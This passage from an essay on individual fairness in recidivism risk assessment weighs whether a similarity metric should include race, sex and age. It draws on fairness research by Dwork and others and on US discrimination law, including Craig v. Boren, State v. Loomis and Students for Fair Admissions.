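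These explanations are the best support for using the levels of scrutiny to choose a metric. They are partly judgments about how often each attribute is relevant to a legitimate purpose, and a similarity metric also reflects a judgment about relevance. Preventing crime is a legitimate purpose, and offending varies with age. A regulator who must set one metric before seeing every tool that agencies will use could reasonably start from the courts' presumptions. This would also prevent the agency or vendor, which benefits from larger distances, from making the choice.

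Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues more generally against treating all protected attributes alike, and criticises fairness research for swapping race, gender and other attributes in and out of the same formulas. Wang wants researchers to justify explicitly any method they carry over from one attribute to another, and mentions the levels of scrutiny as one reason the law may permit an algorithm to use some attributes but not others. This supports considering race, sex and age separately, though Wang is writing about model inputs.

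For sex, however, the courts presume against differential treatment. The majority in *Cleburne* wrote that gender "generally provides no sensible ground for differential treatment". A regulator who strictly followed this presumption would leave out sex until someone showed that it was relevant to the particular task. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government can try to show this.

Justice Stevens joined the majority in *Cleburne* but wrote separately that he had never been persuaded by the idea of distinct standards. He saw "a continuum of judgmental responses" to different kinds of classification. If he is right, the cases fit a metric that weights each attribute better than one that simply includes or leaves it out. Race would get zero weight, sex a small weight, and age a larger one. But judges don't specify the weights, so we can't tell from the case law whether the earlier example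 metric gives sex too much weight by counting a difference in sex as much as ten years of age.

### The arguments for each attribute

Nguyen and colleagues rely on the levels of scrutiny less than the experiment paper's conclusion might suggest, using them as an explicit reason only for age. They argue that because age gets the least demanding review, it is more likely than race or sex to be justifiable in an individual fairness evaluation. Their other arguments for age concern legal age thresholds, violence and leniency. The threshold argument, in which a juvenile and a young adult have different records because they faced different standards of proof, depends on how the metric combines its features.

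The leniency argument is that some judges are more lenient with younger offenders, so a metric that includes age might reveal a judge who does this inconsistently for defendants of similar ages. It's not obvious why the metric needs age for this, since two 20-year-olds of the same sex with the same record are at distance zero either way. Including age can help an auditor indirectly, by increasing the distance between a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old so that the audit no longer flags differences in their treatment that a general policy of leniency explains. The remaining alerts would be more informative, but they would be evidence about the judge's decisions, not the risk tool.

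The main remaining argument for including age is that it is a proxy for rates of violence, and Nguyen and colleagues make the same argument for sex. They reason that people with similar rates of violence should tend to get similar predictions. They also support including sex by noting that showing it to people in their survey experiment did not significantly change judgments of fairness. But showing race didn't either, so this result can't be a reason to include sex and leave out race.

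Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the same reasoning about violence could be used to justify including race. They cite a study of urban juveniles in which race, but not sex, was significantly correlated with starting to drink alcohol under age. Another study found higher levels of aggression among Black juveniles than among Hispanic ones. They contrast these with a 2003 study by McNulty and Bellair, in which community disadvantage explained the correlation between race and violence in comparisons of Black adolescents with other groups. They argue that if the correlation is a product of historical discrimination, a fairness evaluation should not use it. They also argue that almost everyone would call it unfair for two defendants who are identical except for race to get opposite labels.

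This doesn't yet distinguish race from age and sex. The higher rates of violence among men and young people also have underlying causes that researchers can look for. If finding such a cause is a reason to drop race, it would also be a reason to drop age or sex. Replacing race with community disadvantage in the metric would create another problem, since a tool could then give higher scores to defendants from poor neighbourhoods.

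Constitutional law can partly justify leaving out race while including age, even if both predict violence. Under strict scrutiny, a racial correlation does not become an acceptable basis for a decision just because it is accurate, while under rational basis review an imperfect generalization about age usually is acceptable. Including sex is harder to justify, because the Supreme Court has also rejected accurate statistics about sex as a basis for decisions.

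### *Craig v. Boren* and *State v. Loomis*

Oklahoma used to allow the sale of 3.2% beer to women at 18 but to men only at 21. The state defended this as a traffic safety measure, and one of its surveys showed that police had arrested 2% of men and 0.18% of women aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving. In *Craig v. Boren*, the Supreme Court agreed that traffic safety was important but struck down the law because the sex difference was too weak a basis for it. It refused to let the state rely on "statistically measured but loose-fitting generalities" about how groups drink.

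This law can violate individual fairness even under a metric that includes sex. Suppose the weight on sex equals the gap between the two arrest rates, about 0.018. The law bars every 18-year-old man from buying the beer and no 18-year-old woman, so the statistical distance between their outcomes is 1, far above the limit. With a weight of 1, the law would pass. *Craig* gives a regulator a reason to keep the weight on sex small and to require evidence of the size of the difference as well as its existence.

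The best-known ruling on sex in a risk tool is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales, and the trial judge mentioned the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

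Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check the accuracy of a proprietary tool, the tool relied on group data when he was entitled to an individualized sentence, and it took gender into account. He cited *Craig* to argue that a generalization about gender can be accurate and still unconstitutional. But the judges noted in the full opinion on FindLaw that he did not bring an equal protection claim, so they considered only whether the sentencing judge had violated due process by sentencing him on the basis of gender.

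The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's claim that the use of gender in his risk assessment violated due process. Both sides appeared to agree that men reoffend more on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both sexes. It concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate, which benefited defendants as well as the justice system. It also found that Loomis had not proved that the trial judge relied on gender. Nguyen and colleagues could fairly cite this as judicial support for treating sex as a relevant fact. However, the decision does not establish that a risk tool's use of sex would survive intermediate scrutiny, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

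The parties in *Loomis* disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it was a risk factor, while the state said COMPAS assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each person with a reference group of the same gender. These two methods can have opposite effects. Using gender as a risk factor raises men's scores above those of women with the same record. But if women generally get lower raw scores, ranking them only against other women can give a woman a higher final score than a man with the same raw score. A symmetric metric that includes sex would allow either method as long as the gap stayed within the limit, even though at most one of them would match the court's reasoning about accuracy.

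The court accepted sex as an input, but it also limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. Reports that include COMPAS scores must also include a warning to judges about several weaknesses, including that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

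The Supreme Court has since upheld other sex classifications. In June 2026 it ruled six to three that West Virginia and Idaho may bar transgender athletes from girls' and women's sports teams (JURIST, *Supreme Court upholds West Virginia, Idaho bans on transgender athletes*, 2026). The law firm summary Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides West Virginia v. B.P.J. ex rel. Jackson* reports that the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, so a sex classification can survive this test. But the ruling concerned eligibility for sports teams. Using men's higher crime rate to predict that a particular man will commit a crime is much closer to the generalization in *Craig*.

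### From government classifications to a metric

All these rulings concern what a government may classify by, so they are mainly about model inputs. No court has ruled on metric inputs.

If a regulator's metric gave race a positive weight, the regulator would certify tools that score Black and white defendants with the same record differently because of their race. An agency that used such a tool would be classifying by race, and courts would apply strict scrutiny even if the metric allowed the difference. Leaving out race keeps the regulator from approving tools that judges would very likely strike down. Leaving out age, however, would lead it to reject tools that easily satisfy the Constitution. Sex is in between. Including it may lead the regulator to approve some tools that fail intermediate scrutiny, but leaving it out may lead the regulator to reject some that would pass.

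State rules for risk assessment do not resolve the matter. In their legal survey, Nguyen and colleagues found that some list age and sex as risk factors, but that the rules contradict one another from state to state. Where a state tells an agency to use age, the practical argument for including age in the metric is that the agency would otherwise fail the fairness test for following its instructions. A rule that forbids a tool to use sex has no equally clear implication, because the metric only limits how differently the tool may treat two people. The tool would have to leave sex out of its inputs in any case, but a metric that counted sex would still let it treat men and women differently through proxies.

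State constitutions can also change the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues note that California applies strict scrutiny to sex, so the argument from scrutiny would produce a metric there that leaves out both race and sex, even though the evidence about violence is the same as anywhere else. The argument can't support one metric for every recidivism risk tool in the United States unless only federal law counts.

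The levels of scrutiny also do not work like weights. Strict scrutiny permits a racial classification if the justification is strong enough, but a distance of zero permits none, so on race the metric is stricter than the Constitution. Some lawyers defend race-aware algorithms on the ground that race can be used to reduce unfairness. On sex the metric may be more lenient. A weight of 0.10 allows any difference up to 0.10 without justification, while intermediate scrutiny requires the government to justify every classification, even a small one. The government can lose even under rational basis review, as the city did in *Cleburne*.

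A regulator could deal with this by using the metric as a first test. A tool that treated people more differently than the metric allowed would fail immediately. If a tool passed, any use of sex would still require evidence that it improved predictions and that other permitted information could not provide the same improvement. This would keep the order of the constitutional presumptions without treating a trait's inclusion in the metric as legal permission to use it. It would also make the case for including sex much weaker than the case for including age.

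### Credit and employment

Xiang and Raji (2019) remind machine learning researchers in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* that the Constitution mostly restricts government. Private lenders and employers are subject to statutes, which rank race, age and sex differently than the Constitution does.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex. It allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age, provided that the system does not count age against applicants who are 62 or older. A metric based on this law would leave out race and sex and include age, subject to that restriction.

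In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race and by sex in the same provision, with a narrow exception for jobs that require one sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, and it allows an employer to favour an older worker over a younger one but not the reverse. A symmetric metric can't express that rule, but a separate limit for each direction can.

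A task-specific metric can place a man and a woman further apart for sentencing than for hiring, since sex may be relevant to one task and not another. This may seem odd to someone who thinks that the similarity of two people depends only on facts about them. But relevance does not explain why the law treats these cases differently. A pension fund has a strong interest in how long people live, which sex helps predict, yet the law forbids the fund to use it. Legal rules reflect decisions about who should bear the burden of a generalization, as well as findings about which traits are predictive.

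### Changes in the law on race

The constitutional argument for leaving out race has become stronger since Xiang and Raji wrote in 2019. They explained that the Supreme Court then prohibited racial quotas and point systems in university admissions but let universities consider race as one of many factors. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority found the programmes' goals too vague for judges to measure, and objected that the programmes used race as a negative for some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no clear end point. An agency that wanted to use race in a risk score would now find it very hard to satisfy strict scrutiny, even to help a disadvantaged group.

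Xiang and Raji distinguish two aims of discrimination law. The first, anti-classification, is to avoid sorting people by protected attributes at all. The second, anti-subordination, is to break down hierarchies between groups, if necessary by treating the groups differently. A metric that ignores race fits the first aim and, like current law, protects white and Black defendants equally. Someone who cares mainly about the second aim could agree that everything above describes the law and still want a different metric.

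Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, in which someone treats a person worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has worse results for one group. Xiang and Raji point out that neither matches its usual definition in machine learning. Disparate treatment depends on intent, which an algorithm can't have, so using race as an input is not automatically disparate treatment. Showing a gap in outcomes is only the first step in a disparate impact case. The defendant can then justify the practice, and the claimant can respond by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

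A risk tool that passes under a race-blind metric can still have a disparate impact, for example if one racial group is younger than another. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed such rules from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination by recipients of federal funds. Many state courts, prisons and police departments receive money from the department. The order could not repeal statutes such as Title VII, which expressly covers disparate impact in employment, and states can keep their own rules. But a state agency whose tool produces a racial gap through age or criminal record now has less reason to expect a federal challenge, so the weight the metric gives those features matters more.

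## The case for a metric that takes race into account

*Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork and colleagues, uses "awareness" to mean the metric itself, which supplies the knowledge of who is similar to whom. Dwork later explained more specifically, in an interview quoted in Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), that a system needs cross-cultural awareness because the same fact about a person can mean different things in different groups. If she is right, a metric that leaves out race lacks much of this awareness and will sometimes misjudge who is similar.

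### Hidden traces of race

Dwork and colleagues use the term "redundant encodings" for proxies that reveal a deleted attribute. A lender that never asks about race can still rely on them, as in redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because most residents are poor or people of colour. Companies can also rely on such proxies without intending to or knowing it. An online advertiser, the network that places its ads and the person who sees them may all be unaware that browsing history encodes race.

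This is a good argument against relying on blindness, but a weaker one against a race-blind metric. Such a metric can stop a tool from using a proxy for race, such as ZIP code, by leaving out the proxy too. The argument does show that somebody needs data on race, because without it the metric's designer can't find out which features encode race.

### When the same fact means different things

Features that the metric has to keep pose a harder problem. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the majority does the reverse. Suppose the minority has 100 students and the majority 900, half of each group is talented, and the steering is perfect. An employer that hires every finance student gets 450 talented people from the majority and 50 less talented people from the minority.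 It hires half of each group, so statistical parity holds, and 90% of its hires are talented. But it turns away all 50 of the minority's talented students.

A metric that counts field of study and ignores group membership has the same fault. It puts all engineering students at distance zero from each other, so the employer must treat a talented minority engineering student exactly like a less talented one from the majority. It also puts the talented minority engineering student far from a talented majority finance student, so the employer may treat them very differently.

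Something similar could happen with criminal records. Suppose police arrest Black people twice as often as white people for the same conduct. Ten arrests on a Black defendant's record then indicate about as much offending as five on a white defendant's. A metric that ignores race would put these two defendants five arrests apart. It would also put the Black defendant at distance zero from a white defendant with ten arrests, who has offended about twice as much. A metric that used race to interpret the record would halve the Black defendant's arrests before comparing. This would bring some pairs closer together, so the tool would have to treat them more alike than a race-blind metric would require, whereas adding 0.10 to the distance whenever two people differ in race only gives the tool more freedom to treat them differently.

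The students and the factor of two are hypothetical. The argument shows that a race-blind metric can be wrong, but the size of the error depends on the feature and the place, and a regulator would have to measure it. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, cites another hypothesis about risk tools, that stable housing may predict reoffending less well for minorities than for white people. If so, a tool that counted housing the same way for everyone would overstate the risk of minority defendants without stable homes.

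### Matching people across groups

Dwork and colleagues think that machine learning can help to construct distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups may need human insight and knowledge of the field. They suggest building a metric for the majority first, then using this knowledge to match each member of the minority with a member of the majority. Computer scientists call this type of problem metric labelling. Each minority member's label is the matched majority member, and the distance between two people is the distance between their labels.

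In the arrest example, the label for a Black defendant with ten arrests would be a white defendant with five. Labelling also takes less work than comparing every mixed pair. With 100 people in one group and 900 in the other, it requires 100 labels instead of 90,000 comparisons.

Expert judgments are still expensive, so Dwork and colleagues ask how many pairs an agency would have to show a panel to get a metric that is never wrong by more than some factor C. With C = 2, every distance would be between half and twice the true one. They leave the question open, though they think known methods would work if a certain fraction of the distances could be wrong by any amount. That exception is uncomfortable because the fairness condition is supposed to protect every pair. If the experts share a racial bias, as Fleisher warns they might, asking more of them will not remove it.

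### Scores of 1400 and 1250

Fleisher describes a university that adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, because the test may be biased and Black applicants typically have less access to preparation for it. Fleisher argues that the right metric for this university treats a white applicant with a score of 1400 and a Black applicant with a score of 1250 as similar.

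A race-blind metric can treat Fleisher's two applicants, a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250, as similar only if it treats every 1400 as similar to every 1250. Suppose instead that a metric puts these two applicants at distance 0.02 but puts two white applicants with the same 150-point gap at distance 0.30. By the triangle inequality, a white and a Black applicant who both have 1250 must then be at least 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 apart, whereas a race-blind metric would put them at distance zero. So to bring Fleisher's two applicants together and still let 150 points count among white applicants, the university needs a metric that also allows it to treat two people with the same score very differently.

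The arrest example has the same consequence. If each arrest adds 0.02 after the correction, a Black and a white defendant with ten arrests each are 0.10 apart. Anyone who thinks that two defendants with identical files must get the same score will reject this metric. Its defenders would reply that the defendants have behaved differently even though their files are identical. For them, changing the race on a file and running the tool again is a poor test of fairness. Fleisher similarly objects that methods requiring the same result after such a change rule out affirmative action from the start.

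Fleisher contrasts this university with another, whose system has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants when files are otherwise equal. This preference helps it predict who will succeed, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. A designer could write a metric under which this system is individually fair too. Both metrics take race into account, and Fleisher concludes that distinguishing the acceptable one from the unacceptable one requires a moral judgment.

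The two metrics differ, though, in which pairs of applicants they place close together. Under the first, the 0.28 between applicants with equal scores could in theory favour the white applicant. But the Black applicant with 1250 must do almost as well as the white applicant with 1400, so to favour the white applicant in this way, the university would have to prefer a white applicant with 1250 to a white applicant with 1400. A metric that only adds distance for race provides no such protection.

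### Fair affirmative action

Two groups may remain far apart even with a corrected metric. Dwork and colleagues therefore describe a method, which they call fair affirmative action, that imposes statistical parity while keeping as much individual fairness as possible.

In their example, a lender has a better and a worse loan offer to advertise. The metric puts people with good credit very far from people with poor credit, and people within each group at almost zero distance from each other. Out of 1,000 people, 100 belong to a minority, and 90 of these have poor credit. Of the other 900, 90 have poor credit. If the lender shows the better offer to everyone with good credit, it reaches 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority.

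Let p be the chance of seeing the better offer for someone with poor credit, and q the chance for someone with good credit. The averages are

minority: 0.9p + 0.1q,
majority: 0.1p + 0.9q.

These are equal only if p = q. Parity and the full Lipschitz condition together would therefore force the lender to ignore credit.

Dwork and colleagues keep the condition within each group and relax it between the groups. They first match each minority member with a probability distribution over the majority, so that the matches as a whole are spread evenly across the majority. Similar minority members must get similar matches, and the average distance to the matches should be as small as possible. The lender then solves the usual optimisation problem for the majority alone, using a loss function that also counts the minority members matched to each person:

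L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + Σ μₓ(y) L(x, a), summed over minority members x,

where μₓ(y) is the probability that x's match is y. Each minority member gets the average treatment of his or her matches. (The lender can also leave out the second term, for example because it knows too little about the minority to have a view.)

In the example, 90% of the majority have good credit, so 90% of the minority's matches must have good credit too. The ten minority members with good credit match with majority members who also have good credit. Each of the other 90 must have an 8/9 chance of matching with someone who has good credit. If the lender still shows the better offer only to those majority members who have good credit, minority members have a 90% chance of seeing it on average. A minority member with poor credit has an 89% chance, while a majority member with poor credit has none.

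Those last two people are almost at distance zero, so this is close to the largest possible violation. Dwork and colleagues prove that the worst violation for each minority member, averaged over all minority members, can't exceed the average distance in the matching, which is 0.8 here if opposite sides are at distance 1. The limit is therefore weakest when the groups are far apart, which is also when parity requires the most enforcement. If the example used criminal records instead of credit, a Black defendant with a long record could have an 89% chance of a low-risk label while a white defendant with the same record had none.

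As an alternative, Dwork and colleagues suggest replacing the metric with the closest one under which the Earthmover distance between the groups is small. They connect this with the view that unequal access to resources leaves some people's potential undeveloped, so the strongest members of one group are really similar to those of the other.

Adjusting the metric and relaxing the condition may lead to much the same decisions, but they need different justifications. Someone who adjusts the metric claims that the original distances between the groups were wrong. Relaxing the condition can be justified if those distances are unreliable, or as preferential treatment if they are right. For a risk tool, evidence that arrests overstate Black defendants' offending supports an adjustment and indicates how large it should be. If a gap in reoffending remains after that correction, closing it means treating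 some people as less risky than they are, which has to be justified on grounds other than the metric. Dwork and colleagues also leave open how to handle overlapping protected groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age.

### What courts may treat as a racial classification

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) argue that courts will probably view most methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action and apply strict scrutiny. Their main precedent is *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points out of 150. In the same year, the Court upheld the university's law school system, which considered race without giving it a fixed number of points. An algorithm can't do this, because any use it makes of race has a numerical weight. Fleisher's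 example, with its extra SAT points, looks very much like the system in *Gratz*.

Ho and Xiang consider several defences and find them weak. A designer could say that race is only one factor among many, but Michigan also counted grades, test scores and essays. The designer could use race to train the model and then withhold it, as Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie have proposed for risk tools, or use proxies for race to help a minority. Both methods look more neutral, but the first can lose the information that makes awareness useful, and a court may recognise the purpose of the second. Good intentions don't lower the legal standard. In *Parents Involved* (2007), the Court struck down Seattle's use of race as a tiebreaker in assigning pupils to schools, although the aim was integration.

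Ho and Xiang prefer a defence that comes from government contracting. Courts have allowed agencies to give minority-owned firms explicit numerical advantages, such as a price adjustment on their bids, if there is strong evidence that the government's own discrimination contributed to the disparity. Ho and Xiang want designers to measure the effect of past discrimination and correct for exactly that amount. An agency that counted two of a Black defendant's arrests as one would need a study to support that ratio.

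They apply the same reasoning to sex in *Loomis*. If courts have been more lenient towards women, women's reconviction rate is lower partly because of that leniency, and a tool that uses sex would build it into the score.

Responsibility is the main difficulty for risk tools, because police make the arrests while a court or prison uses the score. Ho and Xiang admit that their approach would leave much bias uncorrected for this kind of reason. They point out that in *Croson* (1989), a contracting case, the Supreme Court reasoned that a government could remedy discrimination by others in which it was only a "passive participant". But the Court struck down the city's plan. Ho and Xiang also wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions*. The majority in that case still recognised remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law as a compelling interest, so the defence remains available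 but narrow.

Kim thinks that Ho and Xiang, like Bent, are wrong to treat these methods as discrimination that needs an excuse. On Kim's reading, strict scrutiny applies when the government uses racial classifications to make decisions about individuals, not to everything that officials do with race in mind. The Supreme Court showed no concern about Texas's plan to admit the top 10% of each high school class to its state university, though legislators adopted it to increase racial diversity. A federal court also rejected a challenge to the census questions on race, because collecting the information is different from using it.

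By this standard, an agency may collect more data on an underrepresented group, change what the tool predicts, or drop a feature that discrimination has distorted. Kim's example of such a feature in predicting recidivism is the criminal history of a defendant's relatives, which the defendant can't control and which may reflect biased policing. But adjusting scores to produce proportional outcomes is probably unlawful, and fair affirmative action does something very similar.

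Kim considers it legally uncertain whether models may use race while making predictions, and argues that some should be lawful. If a model gives housing a different weight for each racial group, the effect on a defendant depends on housing as well as race, and some white defendants may benefit. There is also no single correct model that would show what score a person would have received if the model had not used race. These arguments are less convincing for a metric that halves Black defendants' arrest counts, because the correction always works in the same direction and a white defendant with ten arrests can tell from the rule what difference race makes.

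Kim makes a better point about criminal justice. Affirmative action usually concerns scarce goods, such as jobs or university places, but prison is not one. Lowering a Black defendant's risk score need not raise anyone else's, so it's odd to call the correction a burden on white defendants. But *Gratz* concerned a benefit, and a low-risk rating can also bring benefits, such as extra credit towards early release.

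### The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores

Congress has prohibited one way of matching people across racial groups. In the 1980s, the Department of Labor used its General Aptitude Test Battery to refer applicants for jobs. Ranking applicants by raw score would have produced large racial disparities, so the department converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's racial group. According to Bent, a raw score of 300 might put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd. In effect, the department matched the Black applicant with a white applicant who had a higher raw score, much as metric labelling would.

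The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended this. Employers may no longer adjust the scores of "employment related tests", or use different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. (Courts have still let employers ask for 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women, on the ground that the two are equally hard.)

Bent argues that the ban does not cover machine learning. The ban mentions only tests, while other parts of the same statute refer to employment practices in general, and the debates in Congress were about ability tests like the department's. In Bent's view, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could still require a grade average of 3.0 from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants. The textual argument is reasonable, but a judge might well decide that an algorithm that scores applicants is a test. The ban doesn't apply to courts or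 prisons. It matters here mainly because it shows that lawmakers rejected this kind of comparison even when it was meant to reduce disparities.

Bent suggests that individual fairness might count as "race-aware but race-neutral" under the Constitution, because it compares people on relevant variables and not by group. But Bent is describing a metric built from nonsensitive features, which is race-blind. To treat a minority engineer as similar to a majority finance student, a metric must use group membership. Bent's argument therefore defends a race-blind metric, the kind that the example was meant to show is inadequate.

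### Race in the audit but not in the decision

An auditor can test a system against data that the system never receives, an observation that Dwork and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Race could therefore be used in the audit but not in the decision. Whether this compromise works depends on how the auditor uses race.

The metric can ignore race while the auditor uses racial data to look for proxies, compare average scores and test files with the race changed. This arrangement is very likely lawful. Feingold (2024) points out that *Students for Fair Admissions* did not require universities to hide applicants' race from the people deciding on admission, although the plaintiff had asked for that in its complaint against Harvard. An auditor who makes no decisions about individuals should face even less legal risk. Kim also considers it lawful to audit a deployed tool for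 unjustified racial disparities and then change it, as long as the change doesn't upset legitimate expectations.

But this kind of audit doesn't solve the problem of the engineers and the finance students, which requires race in the metric. Suppose the metric halves Black defendants' arrests, but the tool doesn't use race. The tool must then give the same score to everyone with the same number of arrests and otherwise identical files. Since a Black defendant with ten arrests is at distance zero from a white defendant with five, the tool passes the audit only if it scores ten arrests the same as five. The same holds for eight arrests and four, and for six and three, so the tool can make very little use of arrests. In the hiring example, the employer would have to ignore field of study. The audit can reveal that a feature is misleading, but a tool without race can't interpret that feature differently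 for each group. The agency has to find a replacement that means the same in both groups or accept less accurate predictions.

The metric also raises a legal problem because it would classify every defendant by race and a regulator would use it to reject tools, even though no decision would use race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion test because no Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination. Kim reads the decision as protecting candidates who had already prepared for and taken the test, and Bent considers a similar reading plausible. If that reading is right, a regulator who sets the metric in advance and requires changes only for future defendants has a reasonable defence.

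That defence may not last. Kim wrote while *Students for Fair Admissions* was still pending and expected a ruling specific to higher education. Asif and Roloff (2025), in *Standing on Stare Decisis After Students for Fair Admissions*, agree that the decision binds only educational institutions, but describe the Court's approach as broad and unrestrained. *The Widening Effect of Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) quotes the majority's statement that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it", which is hard to reconcile with a metric that classifies people by race. Johnson (2025), in *Race, Affirmative Action, Antidiscrimination, and the Roberts Court*, observes that the Court has so far declined to adopt the most far-reaching arguments for colourblindness, but expects it to hear challenges to long-standing civil rights laws.

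A regulator could reduce the legal risk by using the race-aware metric only for research. If the research showed that the same number of arrests reflects different amounts of offending for Black and white defendants, the regulator could lower the weight on arrests for everyone and leave race out of the official metric. At 0.02 per arrest, a race-blind metric lets a tool separate a Black defendant with ten arrests from a white defendant with five by up to 0.10, even though the two are assumed to have offended equally. Lowering the weight to 0.01 halves that limit to 0.05, but it also halves the limit for two white defendants with ten and five arrests, whose different levels of offending justified the larger gap.

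## The case for leaving out age and sex as well

Critics who want a race-aware metric think that Nguyen and colleagues leave out too much, but one can object that they should leave out age and sex as well. Defendants do not choose their race, age or sex. If that is a reason to put people who differ only in race at distance zero, it may be a reason to do the same for people who differ only in age or sex. In the earlier example metric, a 20-year-old man and a 45-year-old woman with the same record are 0.35 apart. Without age and sex, they are at distance zero, so a tool must give them the same chance of the high-risk label. PATTERN would fail this requirement because it uses both age and sex.

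### The argument from control

Gillen, Jung and colleagues mention a metric of this kind in passing in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018). They design an algorithm for a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot write down a metric. The algorithm learns from the violations the regulator points out. They suggest the regulator might want a metric that counts only attributes people can change in principle, which excludes race, age and gender. They don't defend this choice, but use it to illustrate that a fairness metric can be separate from what the system predicts, and even conflict with it.

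An earlier proposal uses the predicted trait itself as the similarity metric, so any two people who would repay a loan are at distance zero. In a risk tool, that proposal would count age to the extent that it helps predict rearrest, whereas a metric based only on changeable attributes would exclude age however well it predicted rearrest.

Someone might defend a metric that leaves out age and sex as well as race by arguing that people should be able to avoid detention through their own behaviour, because it is one of the heaviest burdens a state can impose. People can't change their age or sex by behaving well, so on this view two people who have behaved in the same way should face the same chance of detention.

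The metric should count features that people control now or controlled in the past, which is a more precise test than whether the features are changeable. Age changes predictably, as Wang notes, but nobody controls it. Nobody can change a conviction from ten years ago either, but the person could have avoided it. This test keeps convictions and drops a relative's criminal record. It also casts doubt on including arrests, since they depend partly on policing.

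I don't think a trait should be left out only because people can't control it. The courts clearly don't apply that rule, since they give age the weakest scrutiny even though people can't control their age any more than their race. States also refuse driving licences to people who cannot see, without suggesting that they are to blame. The argument from lack of control is more convincing when the burden is a punishment than when it is a precaution.

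### Sentencing by group averages

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, makes a more detailed case against basing punishment on demographic or socioeconomic traits. At least twenty states then used risk tools at sentencing in some or all cases, and the tools often counted gender, age, marital status, employment and education. Starr accepts that judges will try to predict crime, but wants them to rely on a defendant's conduct or an individual assessment rather than on such traits.

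On sex, Starr relies on *Craig v. Boren* and related cases, in which the Supreme Court refused to let a government infer what an individual will do from what men or women do on average, even when the average is right. In *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), for example, it stopped lawyers from removing potential jurors because of their sex, although studies suggested that sex predicted how jurors would vote in sexual assault cases.

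Supporters of sex-based scores reply that ignoring sex penalizes women for men's crimes, an argument Starr calls "actuarial fairness." Starr answers that Oklahoma could have said the same in *Craig*, since a higher drinking age for everyone would have restricted young women because of a danger that came mostly from young men. The Court still struck down the state's sex-based law. On Starr's reading, people have no right to a favourable generalization about their sex, just as the state has no right to apply an unfavourable one. Starr also points out that the federal sentencing guidelines forbid judges to consider either race or sex, so a metric that followed them would give both a weight of zero.

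The appeal to individual treatment isn't enough by itself to justify leaving out age and sex. A tool that scores a defendant with three convictions also relies on an average, the rearrest rate of other people with three convictions. Starr concedes that governments have to generalize and objects only to generalizations that are especially harmful or insulting, so the argument needs a way to identify those. For sex, Starr can point to the Supreme Court's cases, but acknowledges that only rational basis review applies to age.

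Starr therefore objects to age on policy grounds. Using age and sex together leads to longer sentences for young men, and in practice mostly for poor young men of colour, whom the prison system already affects most. Starr cites a 2008 estimate that one in nine Black men between 20 and 34 was behind bars. Counting age can also widen the racial gap that a metric allows, as the earlier two-group example showed.

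Young age also raises a defendant's predicted risk, but judges often see it as reducing blame and so as a reason for a lighter sentence. In a small experiment, Starr gave people two fictional cases with slightly different versions of the same crime. Those who saw risk scores gave the longer sentence to the defendant with the higher score, while those who did not gave it to the other defendant, who looked more blameworthy on the facts. Starr calls the results tentative, since real judges might act differently. If judges respond this way, a high score for a 20-year-old could cancel the leniency his age would otherwise earn him.

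John Monahan, a law professor whose work Starr discusses, accepts demographic predictors for civil commitment, in which a court confines someone without convicting them of a crime. At sentencing, he would allow only risk factors that also bear on blame, meaning past and present crimes. A regulator who agreed could leave age and sex out of the metric for sentencing and still consider them for decisions that are not punishment, such as detention before trial.

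### Why sex predicts violence

Another way to decide between attributes is to look at what causes the correlation. Hellman, in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* (2020), proposes that courts ask why sex predicts a trait, as well as how well. If earlier injustice is a plausible cause, and using sex as a predictor would worsen the effects of that injustice, courts should presume that the government may not use sex. Hellman calls this the Anti-Compounding Injustice principle.

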